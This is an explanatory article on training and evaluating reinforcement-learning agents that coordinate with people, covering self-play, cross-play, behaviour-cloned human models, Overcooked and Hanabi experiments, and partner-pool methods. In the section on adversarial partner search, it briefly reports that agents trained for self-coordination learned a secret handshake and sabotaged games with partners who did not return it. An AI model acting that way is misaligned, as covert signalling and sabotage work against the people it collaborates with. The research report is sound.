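# Human-AI Collaboration as a Target for Evaluation and Training in Reinforcement Learning

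## Why an agent that plays well alone can be a poor partner

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. Over many thousands of attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that brought more reward become more frequent. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed so far. In most current work, a neural network computes the policy. The goal of training is to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode, such as one game.

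The field's most famous programs play chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. The goal of research on human-AI collaboration is an agent that performs well with a person on a task where the two share a goal. This difference changes what researchers need to measure and removes the main reason for trusting the training method that produced those programs.

### The return of a pair

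The cleanest setting for the problem is a two-player common-payoff game. Both players receive the same reward, so one player's mistake costs everyone. Call the person's policy $\pi_H$ and the agent's policy $\pi_A$. The joint return is then

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

This is the two-player case of the definition that *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives for teams of any size. $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the shared reward at step $t$, which depends on the state of the game and both players' actions. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less. The expectation averages over chance events and any randomness in the two policies. The team score is the total reward the pair earns in one episode.

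$J$ depends on both the agent's policy $\pi_A$ and the person's policy $\pi_H$, but the engineer controls only $\pi_A$. The person's existing habits and skill level determine $\pi_H$. People do adapt to an agent as they play with it, but the engineer can't count on them to adapt in the way the agent needs. We can therefore say how good an agent is only with respect to a particular partner.

Self-play avoids the difficulty by putting the agent in both seats. The agent trains by playing with or against copies of itself, and the algorithm improves both halves of the pair at once. Cross-play is a test: it seats the agent with partners that somebody trained separately, in the simplest case by running the same training program again from a different random starting point, or seed. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well with a partner never met before, without practice together. Hu,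 Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, pose it as a problem for designers who may agree on a learning method beforehand but not on the strategies that come out of it. Car makers whose vehicles will meet on the road are in roughly this position. (Human drivers have agreed to no learning method at all, so the human case is harder than the formal one.)

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also involves people in training, but as judges. They evaluate an agent's outputs or behaviour, often by choosing the better of two samples. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and the agent then trains to score well on its predictions. People therefore help define $R$, but they need not act alongside the agent, so it can learn to satisfy its judges without ever working with one.

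### A slip that helps and a slip that hurts

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two very small games to show why self-play can work when an agent competes against people but fail when it cooperates with them. In each game, the agent goes left or right, then the human goes left or right, and the game ends with a payoff. One table of payoffs describes both games.

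| | Human goes left | Human goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 1 | 8 |
| Agent goes right | 3 | 7 |

In the competitive game, the agent wants the number high and the human wants it low. If the agent goes left, a competent human also goes left, and the number is 1. If the agent goes right, the human's best reply makes it 3. So the agent goes right and plans for 3. If the human then goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7, more than it planned for.

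In the common-payoff game, both players want the shared payoff to be high. With a competent partner, the agent would get 8 by going left and 7 by going right, so it goes left. The human then mistakenly goes left too, and both players get 1, the lowest payoff in the table.

The outcome does not depend on the particular numbers. A competitive planner values each branch by the worst the opponent can do there, so it ends up no worse off if the opponent plays differently than expected. If a planner instead assumes a perfect teammate, it values each branch by the best the two can do together, and a teammate who plays differently can't improve on that.

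Assuming a perfect partner can lower the agent's expected reward. If the partner errs with probability $p$, whichever way the agent went, going left is worth $8(1-p)+p=8-7p$ on average, and going right is worth $7(1-p)+3p=7-4p$. Left is better only when $p$ is below one third. With a partner who errs half the time, going left, which is optimal with a perfect partner, earns 4.5 on average, while going right earns 5.

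The right policy is then the best response, meaning the one that earns the highest expected reward with a given partner or set of partners. To find it, the agent needs $p$, which describes people and so can't be learned from self-play. This information can come from a human model, a program that predicts or imitates what a person would do and stands in for people in training or testing. Researchers usually build human models by behaviour cloning, in which they record people playing and then use supervised learning to fit a policy that maps what each player saw to what that player did. Carroll and colleagues built theirs from recordings of people playing a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked.

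Knowing about the human would help somewhat in the competitive game too, because left has the higher expected payoff against an opponent who makes a mistake more than two-thirds of the time. But an agent that doesn't consider how its opponent plays still gets 3.

Two policies form an equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing policy alone. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, any equilibrium policy guarantees a worst-case result whatever the opponent does. Self-play finds an equilibrium if it converges. A program can therefore learn to play Go well without facing a human and still hold up against a champion, since the champion's departures from perfect play cannot push it below the guaranteed value. Carroll and colleagues offer this argument as a hypothesis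 about why self-play agents held up against people, which seems appropriate because trained networks only approximate an equilibrium.

A policy has no such floor when it plays with a teammate. Its value depends on what the teammate does, and even two players who follow the same equilibrium may be stuck in a bad one. Bard and colleagues describe an extreme case in which no player tries to communicate and every player ignores what the others communicate. Neither player can improve the result by changing only their own policy, because communication helps only when one player sends information and the other uses it.

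Mixed teams of people and self-play-like agents did well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, an apparent counterexample. Carroll and colleagues reply that the agents' individual skill may explain this success, with coordination contributing little. Such results cannot separate the two. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) likewise note that training in a population of agents can produce useful teammates for people in competitive team games, but has failed to produce robust ones in games where all players share the same payoff.

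### Private conventions

Even a human partner who makes no mistakes can ruin the agent's plan if the plan relies on an understanding that the partner does not share.

Strouse and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people who meet face to face and have to get past each other. They succeed if both keep left or both keep right. An agent that only meets itself will settle on one side and has no reason to learn the other, which is why they call self-play agents "brittle and stubborn collaborators". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) quantify the problem in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. If each self-play training run settles at random on swerving left or right, robots from different runs will crash half the time when they meet.

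Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same lever, getting 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and gets a perfect score with itself. But nothing distinguishes that lever from the other eight, so a stranger who also wants the full point will match it about one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. The 0.9-point lever is the only one that two strangers can both single out, but an algorithm maximising the self-play score would never choose it.

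The richest evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, from rank 1 to rank 5, for at most 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a scarce token to give a hint, which names a colour or a rank and identifies every matching card in the partner's hand. Three misplayed cards end the game. Players have too few tokens to communicate everything explicitly, so good teams infer more from a hint than its literal content.

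Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that averaged 24.174 points in self-play, at that time the best result for two players. Reading through the games, they found that the agents used a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, whatever its colour. In over 80% of cases, the partner's next action was to play that card. The convention is clever because players usually know least about their newest card, but a person who hears "red" looks at the red cards instead. The researchers estimated that conventions of this kind carried roughly 40% of the information that passed between the agents.

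Other agents fare no better than people when paired with an agent trained by self-play. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by one self-play method, varying the seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves but only 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it as "play your second". The researchers' "other-play" method made one change to training, shuffling the names of the colours independently for each player so that no signal could depend on a particular colour. This barely changed the self-play score, which was 23.93, but raised the score with separately trained partners to 15.32. Since the colours are interchangeable under the rules, the shuffle removed arbitrary agreements without changing the game. The improvement is therefore good evidence that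 such agreements caused much of the original drop in score.

People also have conventions, so an agent without conventions of its own still wouldn't know theirs. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) detected these human conventions in records of play. For every card played, they computed the exact probability that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. They then subtracted the actual failure rate. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. Simulated pairs of rule-based AI agents showed a gap of −0.6 points, though mostly because those agents played cards they already knew to be safe.

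A more informative comparison is between three AI agents that played with people. People chose cards with about the same literal risk with each agent, 38% to 41%, but their plays failed 34.4% of the time with the agent that gave hints without regard to intent and as little as 14.4% of the time with an agent that reasoned about intent. However, a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards also makes plays fail less often than their literal risk implies, even without a shared code. The human pairs also came from an online community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so casual players probably rely on conventions less.

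Learned agents can develop strong conventions of their own and still lack human ones. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared human pairs with agents trained in five stages, each of which may read more into past actions than the stage before. Pairs of fifth-stage agents averaged 24.16 points, against 18.52 for the human games. But people also use hints that point to a card other than the ones the hint touches. When such a hint named a colour, human plays beat the literal prediction by 61.3 points, while the fifth-stage agents' plays beat it by only 13.7. These plays are rare, making up under 3% of the human total for colour hints. An agent can evidently do without them when its partner is a copy of itself, but scores from those games cannot show whether it could do without them when its partner is a person who gives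 such hints.

### Three things one can score

A benchmark may score an agent alone, with copies of itself, or with people. Scoring it alone, either on a task with no partner or against an opponent, measures individual skill. Scoring it with copies of itself gives $J(\pi_A,\pi_A)$, which also tests whether the agent can coordinate with a partner that shares all its habits. Only $J(\pi_H,\pi_A)$, the score when people supply $\pi_H$, matters to someone who has to work with the agent.

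Hu and colleagues found that one self-play Hanabi agent's score depended heavily on its partner. The agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their training seed. It averaged 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club, who knew the game but were not experts, and lost all its lives in 85% of those games. Ordinary human error must explain part of that drop, but it cannot explain all of it, because the same people, playing the same set of decks, averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by other-play.

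Cross-play falls between the second and third kinds of score, and researchers rely on it because it requires very few resources. Hu and colleagues treat a good cross-play score as necessary for success with people, but the 20.99 above shows that it is not sufficient. Varying the artificial partners' code does not obviously help. Wolski and colleagues trained agents by other-play in 11 different implementations, but all the agents used the same learning rule. The average score was 4.85 across implementations and 4.89 within them. The small difference is reassuring for anyone who wants to compare training methods with few resources, at least for the one method and one game they tested.

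Human models come closer to the target, but a score with a human model is easy to mistake for a score with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests the two separately, with one protocol for a cloned human proxy and another for real participants, who also rate how fluent the collaboration felt. Even with real participants, $\pi_H$ is an average over the people who took part. A Hanabi agent that plays well with members of a board game club may not play well with online players who have studied a convention system, and a single team score for "humans" will not show the difference.

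## Training with a model of human play

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues measured how much an agent gains from even a crude human model. They trained an agent with a behaviour-cloned partner, then counted the points it earned with new partners, first simulated and then human.

Modelling the partner was an older idea. In a published review, one of the paper's referees at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, objected that research on human-robot interaction had dealt with imperfect people for years (NeurIPS, 2019). Carroll and colleagues brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning, where self-play was the usual method, and supplied a game in which others could repeat the test. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use the game.

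### The kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built their simplified Overcooked on a grid, with only onions, dishes and soups. The players put three onions in a pot and wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook. One of them then fills a dish and carries it to the serving area, which earns both players 20 points. On every step, each player moves in one of four directions, does nothing, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of them. A game lasts 400 steps, which people played in one minute, at about seven decisions a second.

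The team scores 20 points for each soup served and none for individual work. The pair faces different demands in the five kitchen layouts.

| Layout | What the pair has to manage | Human games used |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving around a small shared space without colliding | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work by position, since one player is better placed to fill pots and the other to serve | 17 |
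| Coordination Ring | Getting between opposite corners of a ring without blocking each other | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Handing things across, since one player can reach only the ingredients and dishes and the other only the pots and serving area | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Finding out that passing onions over the central counter is quicker than carrying them around it | 15 |

In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, an agent can lose points by wrongly assuming that its partner plays optimally. Suppose the person stands near a finished soup and a supply of dishes, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the layout, the best plan is for the person to turn back for the onion and the agent to serve the soup, but the person can be seen heading for a dish. An agent that plans for an optimal partner still goes to its own dish dispenser, so both fetch dishes for the same soup.

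### From recordings to a training partner

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 steps. They discarded games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could manage alone (220 points, or 11 soups, in Cramped Room). That left 12 to 17 games per layout, which is very little data for a neural network.

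The researchers randomly split these games into two halves and cloned a human model from each. Because they had so few games, they gave the clones 64 hand-designed features, such as the relative positions of the other player and the nearest onion, dish and pot, instead of the raw state of the kitchen. The clones still sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so a hand-written rule made a clone take a random action after three steps in the same place.

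The first clone, which the paper calls BC, became the training partner. The second, H_Proxy, stood in for the person at test time. The researchers trained five versions of each and chose one of each by hand, so that the test clone scored slightly higher than the training clone. They reasoned that a copy usually plays worse than the person it copies, and that the simulated test should reflect this. When paired with themselves, most of the clones scored about as well as an average person in the first three layouts. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

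The next step was to place the training clone inside the environment. If a partner's habits never change, the agent can treat that partner as one more fact about the kitchen, like the cooking time. Write $\hat\pi_H$ for the clone and $\mathcal{T}$ for the rules that give the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and both players' actions. From the agent's side, the kitchen then behaves according to

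$$P'(s'\mid s,a_A)=\sum_{a_H}\hat\pi_H(a_H\mid s)\,\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a_A,a_H)$$

where the sum runs over everything the clone might do. The two-player game is now a one-player problem, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can look for the policy that maximises $J(\hat\pi_H,\pi_A)$, the best response to the clone. Carroll and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly plays a batch of games, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can shift the policy. They also gave small bonuses for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and faded these out as training went on.

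In most layouts, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start never became good players, because the clone delivered soups on its own and the agents received the shared reward whether or not they helped. The researchers therefore began with pure self-play and gradually replaced it with games alongside the clone. In Cramped Room, this transition lasted from step 500,000 to step 3 million. They skipped this stage in Forced Coordination, where neither player earns any reward unless both work.

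### Scores with a simulated person

Carroll and colleagues paired the resulting agent with the test clone and compared it with several others. One had trained by self-play. Another came from a population of three agents that trained with each other, with a modified copy of the best agent periodically replacing the worst. They also used the training clone as an agent, to see how well imitation alone would do. They trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the test clone, which gave it access during training to the partner it would be tested with.

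The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves but struggled to match even the imitation agent when paired with the test clone. The agent trained with the first clone did much better with the test clone than they did and came closer to the gold standard.

The gold standard makes these scores interpretable. A fast program paired with a slow, error-prone partner would be expected to serve fewer soups than two fast programs, and even the gold-standard team scored below self-play agents paired with themselves. Training the agent differently can't recover that loss. But the self-play agent also scored far below the gold standard with the same partner, and the partner's mistakes can't explain that gap, since both agents faced them. The remaining gap between the clone-trained agent and the gold standard comes from training with a slightly wrong model.

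This test favors the method, however, because both clones were trained on games from the same small pool, with the same features and the same kind of network. The training clone is therefore almost certainly a better model of the test clone than of a real person, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

They also tried planners, which search through possible sequences of actions instead of learning by trial and error. One planner computed the best joint plan for the cooks, took its own first step, observed what the partner had done, and planned again. It scored higher than the reinforcement learning agents when paired with a copy of itself. Its score fell drastically when it was paired with the test clone, in large part because it planned for optimal movement and human-like players are much slower.

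A second planner used a human model. It did well when it had the test clone's exact policy. When it planned with the training clone but played with the test clone, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and delivered little or nothing. The loops arose partly because the human model was wrong and partly because the clones were deterministic. The researchers had made each clone always take its most probable action to keep the search manageable, so no random action could break a deadlock. They could also run the planner in only two layouts and for only 100 steps, so they multiplied the scores by four. The PPO agent also trained with a wrong model, but its partner acted with some randomness, and the agent did far better.

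### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 users on Mechanical Turk to test the agents with people. The design was between-subjects, so each person played all five layouts with only one type of agent, either self-play, population-trained or clone-trained.

The clone-trained agent earned more with people than the other two agents did in three layouts, and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. The type of agent had a significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01) in an analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ between groups by more than expected from the scatter within groups. In follow-up comparisons, the clone-trained agent outperformed both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some layouts, a person paired with the clone-trained agent outscored pairs of people. Imitation usually can't exceed the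 players it copies, which is a good reason to use the clone as a training partner rather than as the agent.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from those p-values, which were calculated after the researchers removed 41 of roughly 300 games, many of them because the person was not trying to cook. Users knew their partner was an AI, and some apparently wanted to see what would make it fail. When these games are included, F drops to 4.10 and the lead over self-play falls just short of significance (p = .06). The paper also reports p < .01 for that F, but with 2 and 250 degrees of freedom, p is about .02. The exclusions are reasonable for measuring how an agent does with willing teammates, but an agent in real use would also meet people who deliberately obstruct it.

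One NeurIPS referee noted that the error bars were clearly separate in only two layouts. Another asked about the fixed order in which people played the layouts, since people learn as they play. All three groups in the user study had the same order, so the order cannot explain one agent's advantage over another, but it does make the layouts hard to compare.

A later replication by Strouse and colleagues makes the basic result more convincing. They rebuilt the kitchen, used a different learning algorithm, and had 114 people play with every type of agent. Training with a clone again beat self-play (p < .001), although training with varied artificial partners did even better.

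### People adapt and the clone does not

The clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the test clone. One likely reason is that the training clone was a worse model of real people than of another clone. Another, suggested by Carroll and colleagues, is that people learn to work with whatever agent they get. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because the researchers later improved the training settings and updated the simulations without repeating the user study.

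In Cramped Room, for instance, the self-play agents always took a finished soup right and then down to the serving area, even when the person was standing in the way. People could work this out and keep clear of that corner. The test clone could not, because it chose each action from the current state, with no memory of its partner's earlier actions. Real people therefore made up for some of the self-play agent's rigid habits, which raised its score with them. The clone-trained agent had less to gain because it needed less accommodation. It had also never trained with a partner who adapts, so it had no chance to learn how to benefit from one.

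The researchers describe other rigid habits, though they caution that these are impressions from watching games. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot, and would wait for the person to serve the soup in it while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually relied on everyone moving in one direction for a given part of the task, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots. In the ring, it stuck to the shorter route when carrying a dish to a pot, but tended to adapt to the person's route when bringing onions.

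### How good the human model has to be

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the clone-trained agent did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because the clones played poorly there. Strouse and colleagues also got weak clones in these two layouts.

In *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022), agents trained with a poor model of human play did worse with a simulated person than agents trained by self-play. The simulated person's settings were partly fitted to human data. The poor model was a clone of a player, trained across many layouts at once without hand-designed features, and it delivered no soup when paired with itself. The game runs so fast that real people do nothing on about 55% of steps, and the clone had lowered its prediction error largely by overestimating the chance of waiting.

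The 2019 result therefore depended on features designed by hand for these kitchens. A human model is useful only if it is closer to real human play than the assumption it replaces, which is that the partner plays as well as the agent. That assumption has some support in Overcooked, where Yang and colleagues found that people and self-play agents differ much more in speed than in strategy.

To fix this, they started the clone from the weights of a self-play agent and then trained it further on the recordings. The clone could already cook, so the scarce human data only had to teach it how people fall short of good play. Agents trained with the improved clones scored highest with the simulated person in almost all the test layouts, though sometimes by slim margins. The improved clones had almost the same prediction error on held-out games as the useless one, which never finished a soup. Accuracy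 at predicting people's next actions, the obvious measure of such a model, therefore couldn't be used to distinguish a working partner from a useless one.

Other researchers have combined imitation with planning or changed the imitation method. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) adds a model of the player's inner speech and raises the reward with a human proxy in Cramped Room from 115.8 to 151.8, nearly two more soups per game. Like the gains Yang and colleagues report, this one still needs to be confirmed with real people.

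Even a good clone is reliable only in situations close to the recordings it was trained on. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that its errors compound once play moves outside those situations, and that a single clone gives the agent no practice with differences between people. Reinforcement learning makes the first problem worse, because the agent can steer the clone into states that no human pair ever reached and then optimise for whatever the clone does there. Some agents, including those from the 2019 study, could also fail when somebody left irrelevant dishes on a counter, and none that Knott and colleagues tested scored above 65% on a set of such unusual situations.

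### Human-like or merely noisy?

Carroll and colleagues raise a different explanation for their result. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters many more situations and learns to handle them. If this is the entire benefit, the clone doesn't need to resemble a person, and a suitably erratic artificial partner would work just as well without recordings of human play.

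They thought this unlikely and offered two checks. The first was that population training, which should also make agents more robust, had failed in the same way as self-play. But their population had only three members, and Strouse and colleagues suspect that such a small group lost its diversity. Strouse and colleagues' own population of 32 did significantly better than self-play, so the first check provides little evidence.

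The planners provide better evidence that predicting the partner matters in its own right, at least for a planner in two layouts. A planner can work out a sensible action from any state, so unfamiliar situations should not hurt its play, yet the joint planner still did badly with the test clone and improved once it had the right model of its partner. This doesn't show how much of the PPO agent's improvement came from better prediction and how much from wider experience. The clones also predicted people's actions in the user study far better than the self-play policies did. That is consistent with human-likeness being responsible for the improvement, but the clones would have predicted people well even if the agent had benefited only from their randomness.

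Later work gives the alternative more weight than Carroll and colleagues did. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that slight differences in movement or timing can put an agent in an unfamiliar state where it fails entirely. Carroll and colleagues had wanted to train one agent by self-play on arbitrary layouts, to see whether variety alone would teach it habits that suit people. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that such an agent achieved better cooperation scores with people than population-trained agents did. Zhang and colleagues then varied both layouts and partners, and kept the five original layouts out of training. In tests with 73 people, their method got the highest average scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. They did not compare it with an agent trained with a clone, so their results don't show whether recordings of people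 would still help.

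## Training with varied partners instead of human data

Strouse and colleagues' method, fictitious co-play, beat the clone-trained agent in their replication without training on human data. They reasoned that an agent needs practice with many different partners, and that simulating those partners costs less than recruiting people.

### A pool of frozen partners

In the first of two training stages, 32 agents learn the game separately by self-play. They use the same algorithm and the same kind of network, and differ only in their random seed. The program saves a copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, every 10 million steps, so a run of a billion steps leaves 100 checkpoints. Strouse and colleagues keep three checkpoints per agent, which makes a pool of 96 partners: the untrained agent, the finished agent, and the one whose score came closest to half the final score.

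In the second stage, a new agent plays each game with a partner drawn at random from the pool, and only the new agent learns. If $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{96}$ are the partners, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96}J(\pi_i,\pi_A)$$

which is the best response to the pool as a whole. The partners never change, so the agent has to fit in with them. In a population that learns together, the members can accommodate each other, and they tend to end up playing alike. The agent also has a memory of the game so far, so it can react to signs of what kind of partner it has.

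The different seeds produce partners with different conventions. In Coordination Ring, for example, both players can circulate clockwise or both anticlockwise, and separate self-play runs may settle on either. An agent trained with both kinds of partner can't rely on one direction. The checkpoints add partners with different levels of skill and require no extra training.

Strouse and colleagues trained more agents with altered partner pools to find out which kind of variety mattered. The table gives the average number of soups each pair delivered in a 540-step game. The human proxy is a behaviour clone that the researchers reserved for testing.

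| Test partner | Full pool | Finished agents only | Finished agents only, with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the weaker checkpoints, deliveries with the human proxy fell by more than half. Varying the networks made up part of that loss, but it added nothing to a pool that already had checkpoints (9.9 deliveries). The number of seeds mattered less. With only four seeds at three skill levels, the agent still made 8.4 deliveries with the proxy, far more than an agent trained with 32 experts. The benefit of extra seeds levelled off at about 32.

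Training with weak partners may help because people in this game often stand still. Strouse and colleagues point out that self-play agents rarely train with a teammate who stands still, while the fictitious co-play agent trains with many.

In the study with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games, four in each layout, with agents trained by different methods, and earned 10 cents for every dish served. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent had the highest average score, significantly above teams with the clone-trained agent (t = 7.8), the self-play agent (t = 12.3), and the version of fictitious co-play trained without weaker checkpoints (t = 14.4). The full fictitious co-play agent also used the two cooking pots almost equally, as people did, while the agents trained by the other methods strongly preferred one pot.

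This comparison used very little human data. The clone used as a training partner learned from only half of five recorded games per layout. Recordings of people also indirectly influenced the winning agent, because the researchers chose 32 seeds after seeing how pools of different sizes scored with the human proxy.

### Failures in unfamiliar states

Weak partners may have such a large effect because, like an erratic clone, they take the agent into states that two experts never reach. This explanation has little to do with conventions. *OvercookedV2* tests whether separately trained agents fail together because they lack practice in such states.

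A toy game shows how the two problems can be confused. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even depends only on the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need to agree on one. But agents trained by self-play settle on one button, and Bob then fails with an Alice who presses another, because that bulb never lit up in training. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with every Alice.

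The researchers then trained two groups of ten agents by self-play in each of the five Overcooked kitchens. At intervals, they had the agents in the second group play with each other, saved every tenth state, and started further self-play from the saved states. The agents did not learn from the games with each other, so they could not develop shared conventions by practising together, but they did get practice in situations that the others' play had produced.

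In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, even the ordinary self-play agents scored about as well when paired with each other as when paired with copies of themselves. The scores for the other three layouts are below.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play: with itself | Ordinary self-play: with others | Added starting states: with itself | Added starting states: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
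| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The researchers conclude that failures in the original game come largely from states the agents never saw in training, and that the game is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. The results in Forced Coordination almost completely support this. In Coordination Ring, the gap between the two kinds of score shrank only from 118 points to 71. Players in that layout have to go round in the same direction, so some real disagreement about conventions probably remains.

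The added states also came from games among the same ten agents that were later paired with each other for testing. Each agent had therefore practised in the kinds of situations its test partners would create. An agent that will be paired with a person doesn't get this practice.

Even so, the result weakens many claims about coordination. An agent that can act sensibly from any arrangement of cooks, onions and dishes will score well with strangers even if it has learned nothing about reaching an understanding with them. Fictitious co-play may owe much of its success to this ability. A human partner would still benefit from it, but a high score in Overcooked is weak evidence that the agent could handle a task that requires partners to exchange information.

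### Conventions formed during play

In the original game, both players see the whole kitchen, so neither has to tell the other anything. OvercookedV2 introduces an environment with several recipes and an indicator that shows which one currently earns points. Players see only the area around them, and in the new layouts only one of them can see the indicator.

Some of these kitchens have a button that reveals the recipe for a small penalty. Two strangers can work out what the button does, but self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing a private signal, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the counter. In other kitchens, the player who knows the recipe can only show it by starting to cook.

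The hardest kitchens have no button, but the players find out whether a delivery was correct. Suppose the player who knows the recipe puts an onion on the counter. A stranger has to guess what this means. If the delivery then succeeds, both players know what the onion means and can use the signal again. They have to form this convention during the game, because an agent can't learn in advance which signals a stranger will choose.

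In the simpler of the two kitchens of this kind, where wrong dishes cost points, self-play agents averaged 145 points when paired with themselves and −81 when paired with each other. Adding starting states raised the average between different agents only to −55, so unfamiliar states can't be the main problem. Fictitious co-play agents averaged 6 points with each other. The researchers used a fairly small pool, and a larger one might do better, but every agent in that pool has its own fixed signals. They paired agents only with other agents, so these results don't show how people would cope.

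Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, trained an agent to adjust to its partner from one game to the next. It uses a record of the last five games to predict the best response to that partner. Its training data came from 36 artificial partners with hidden preferences, such as a reward for standing still or a penalty for fetching dishes. Thirty-six people played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents in the Coordination Ring kitchen. Teams with the new agent averaged 63.5 points, against 53.0 for the next best, and half the participants chose it as their best partner. The reported spreads (±9.5 and ±5.1) overlap, so the lead in points is uncertain. The kitchen had no hidden recipe, so the agent had to learn its partner's habits but never had to agree with the partner on what a signal meant.

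### Searching for difficult partners

An agent that trains with a fixed pool of partners keeps meeting ones it can already handle. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds an adversary, a second program that searches for partners the agent handles badly.

The adversary could try to lower the agent's score in a competitive game, but in a common-payoff game the surest way to do that is to refuse to cook, and the agent learns little from such a partner. Earlier researchers found a subtler form of this problem when they rewarded partners for doing well with copies of themselves and badly with others. The partners could learn a secret handshake and sabotage the game whenever the other player didn't return it.

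Chaudhary and colleagues restricted the adversary in two ways. First, it can't write a partner's policy itself. It chooses a list of 16 numbers, and a generative model turns the list into a partner. The researchers had trained this model on 100,000 games between cooperative artificial agents and then frozen it, so the adversary could not teach it to sabotage. Second, the adversary earns a reward for regret, which is the difference between the partner's score with a copy of itself and its score with the agent:

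$$\text{Regret}(\pi_P,\pi_A)=J(\pi_P,\pi_P)-J(\pi_P,\pi_A)$$

A partner that does nothing scores zero both with the agent and with a copy of itself, so it produces no regret. The adversary therefore has to find partners that can cook but that the agent fails to work with. When the researchers rewarded the adversary only for low scores, it mostly kept to one group of poor partners, including one that stood in a corner.

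Forty people tested the new agent in two layouts, playing one round with each of six agents. In a kitchen where soups could be made from onions or tomatoes, the new agent scored 38% higher than the best earlier method. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from those of the two best earlier methods, perhaps because all three were close to the highest possible score. In both layouts, it outscored an agent trained with a model that imitated human play.

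The p-values in this study are as low as $10^{-181}$, which is far too small for forty people playing one round with each agent, so the tests presumably treated something smaller than a game as an independent observation. The 38% improvement is more informative, though it comes from a single layout.

### One partner in many kitchens

The Overcooked agents described so far each learned a single kitchen. In cross-environment cooperation, the method of *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, the agent only ever plays with itself, but the kitchen changes from game to game. A generator takes the walls of one of the five original layouts and places the pots, onions, dishes and serving areas at random, while making sure that the players can still make soup. It can produce up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ kitchens. If $\mathcal{M}$ is this collection and $J_m$ is the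 return in kitchen $m$, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[J_m(\pi_A,\pi_A)\big]$$

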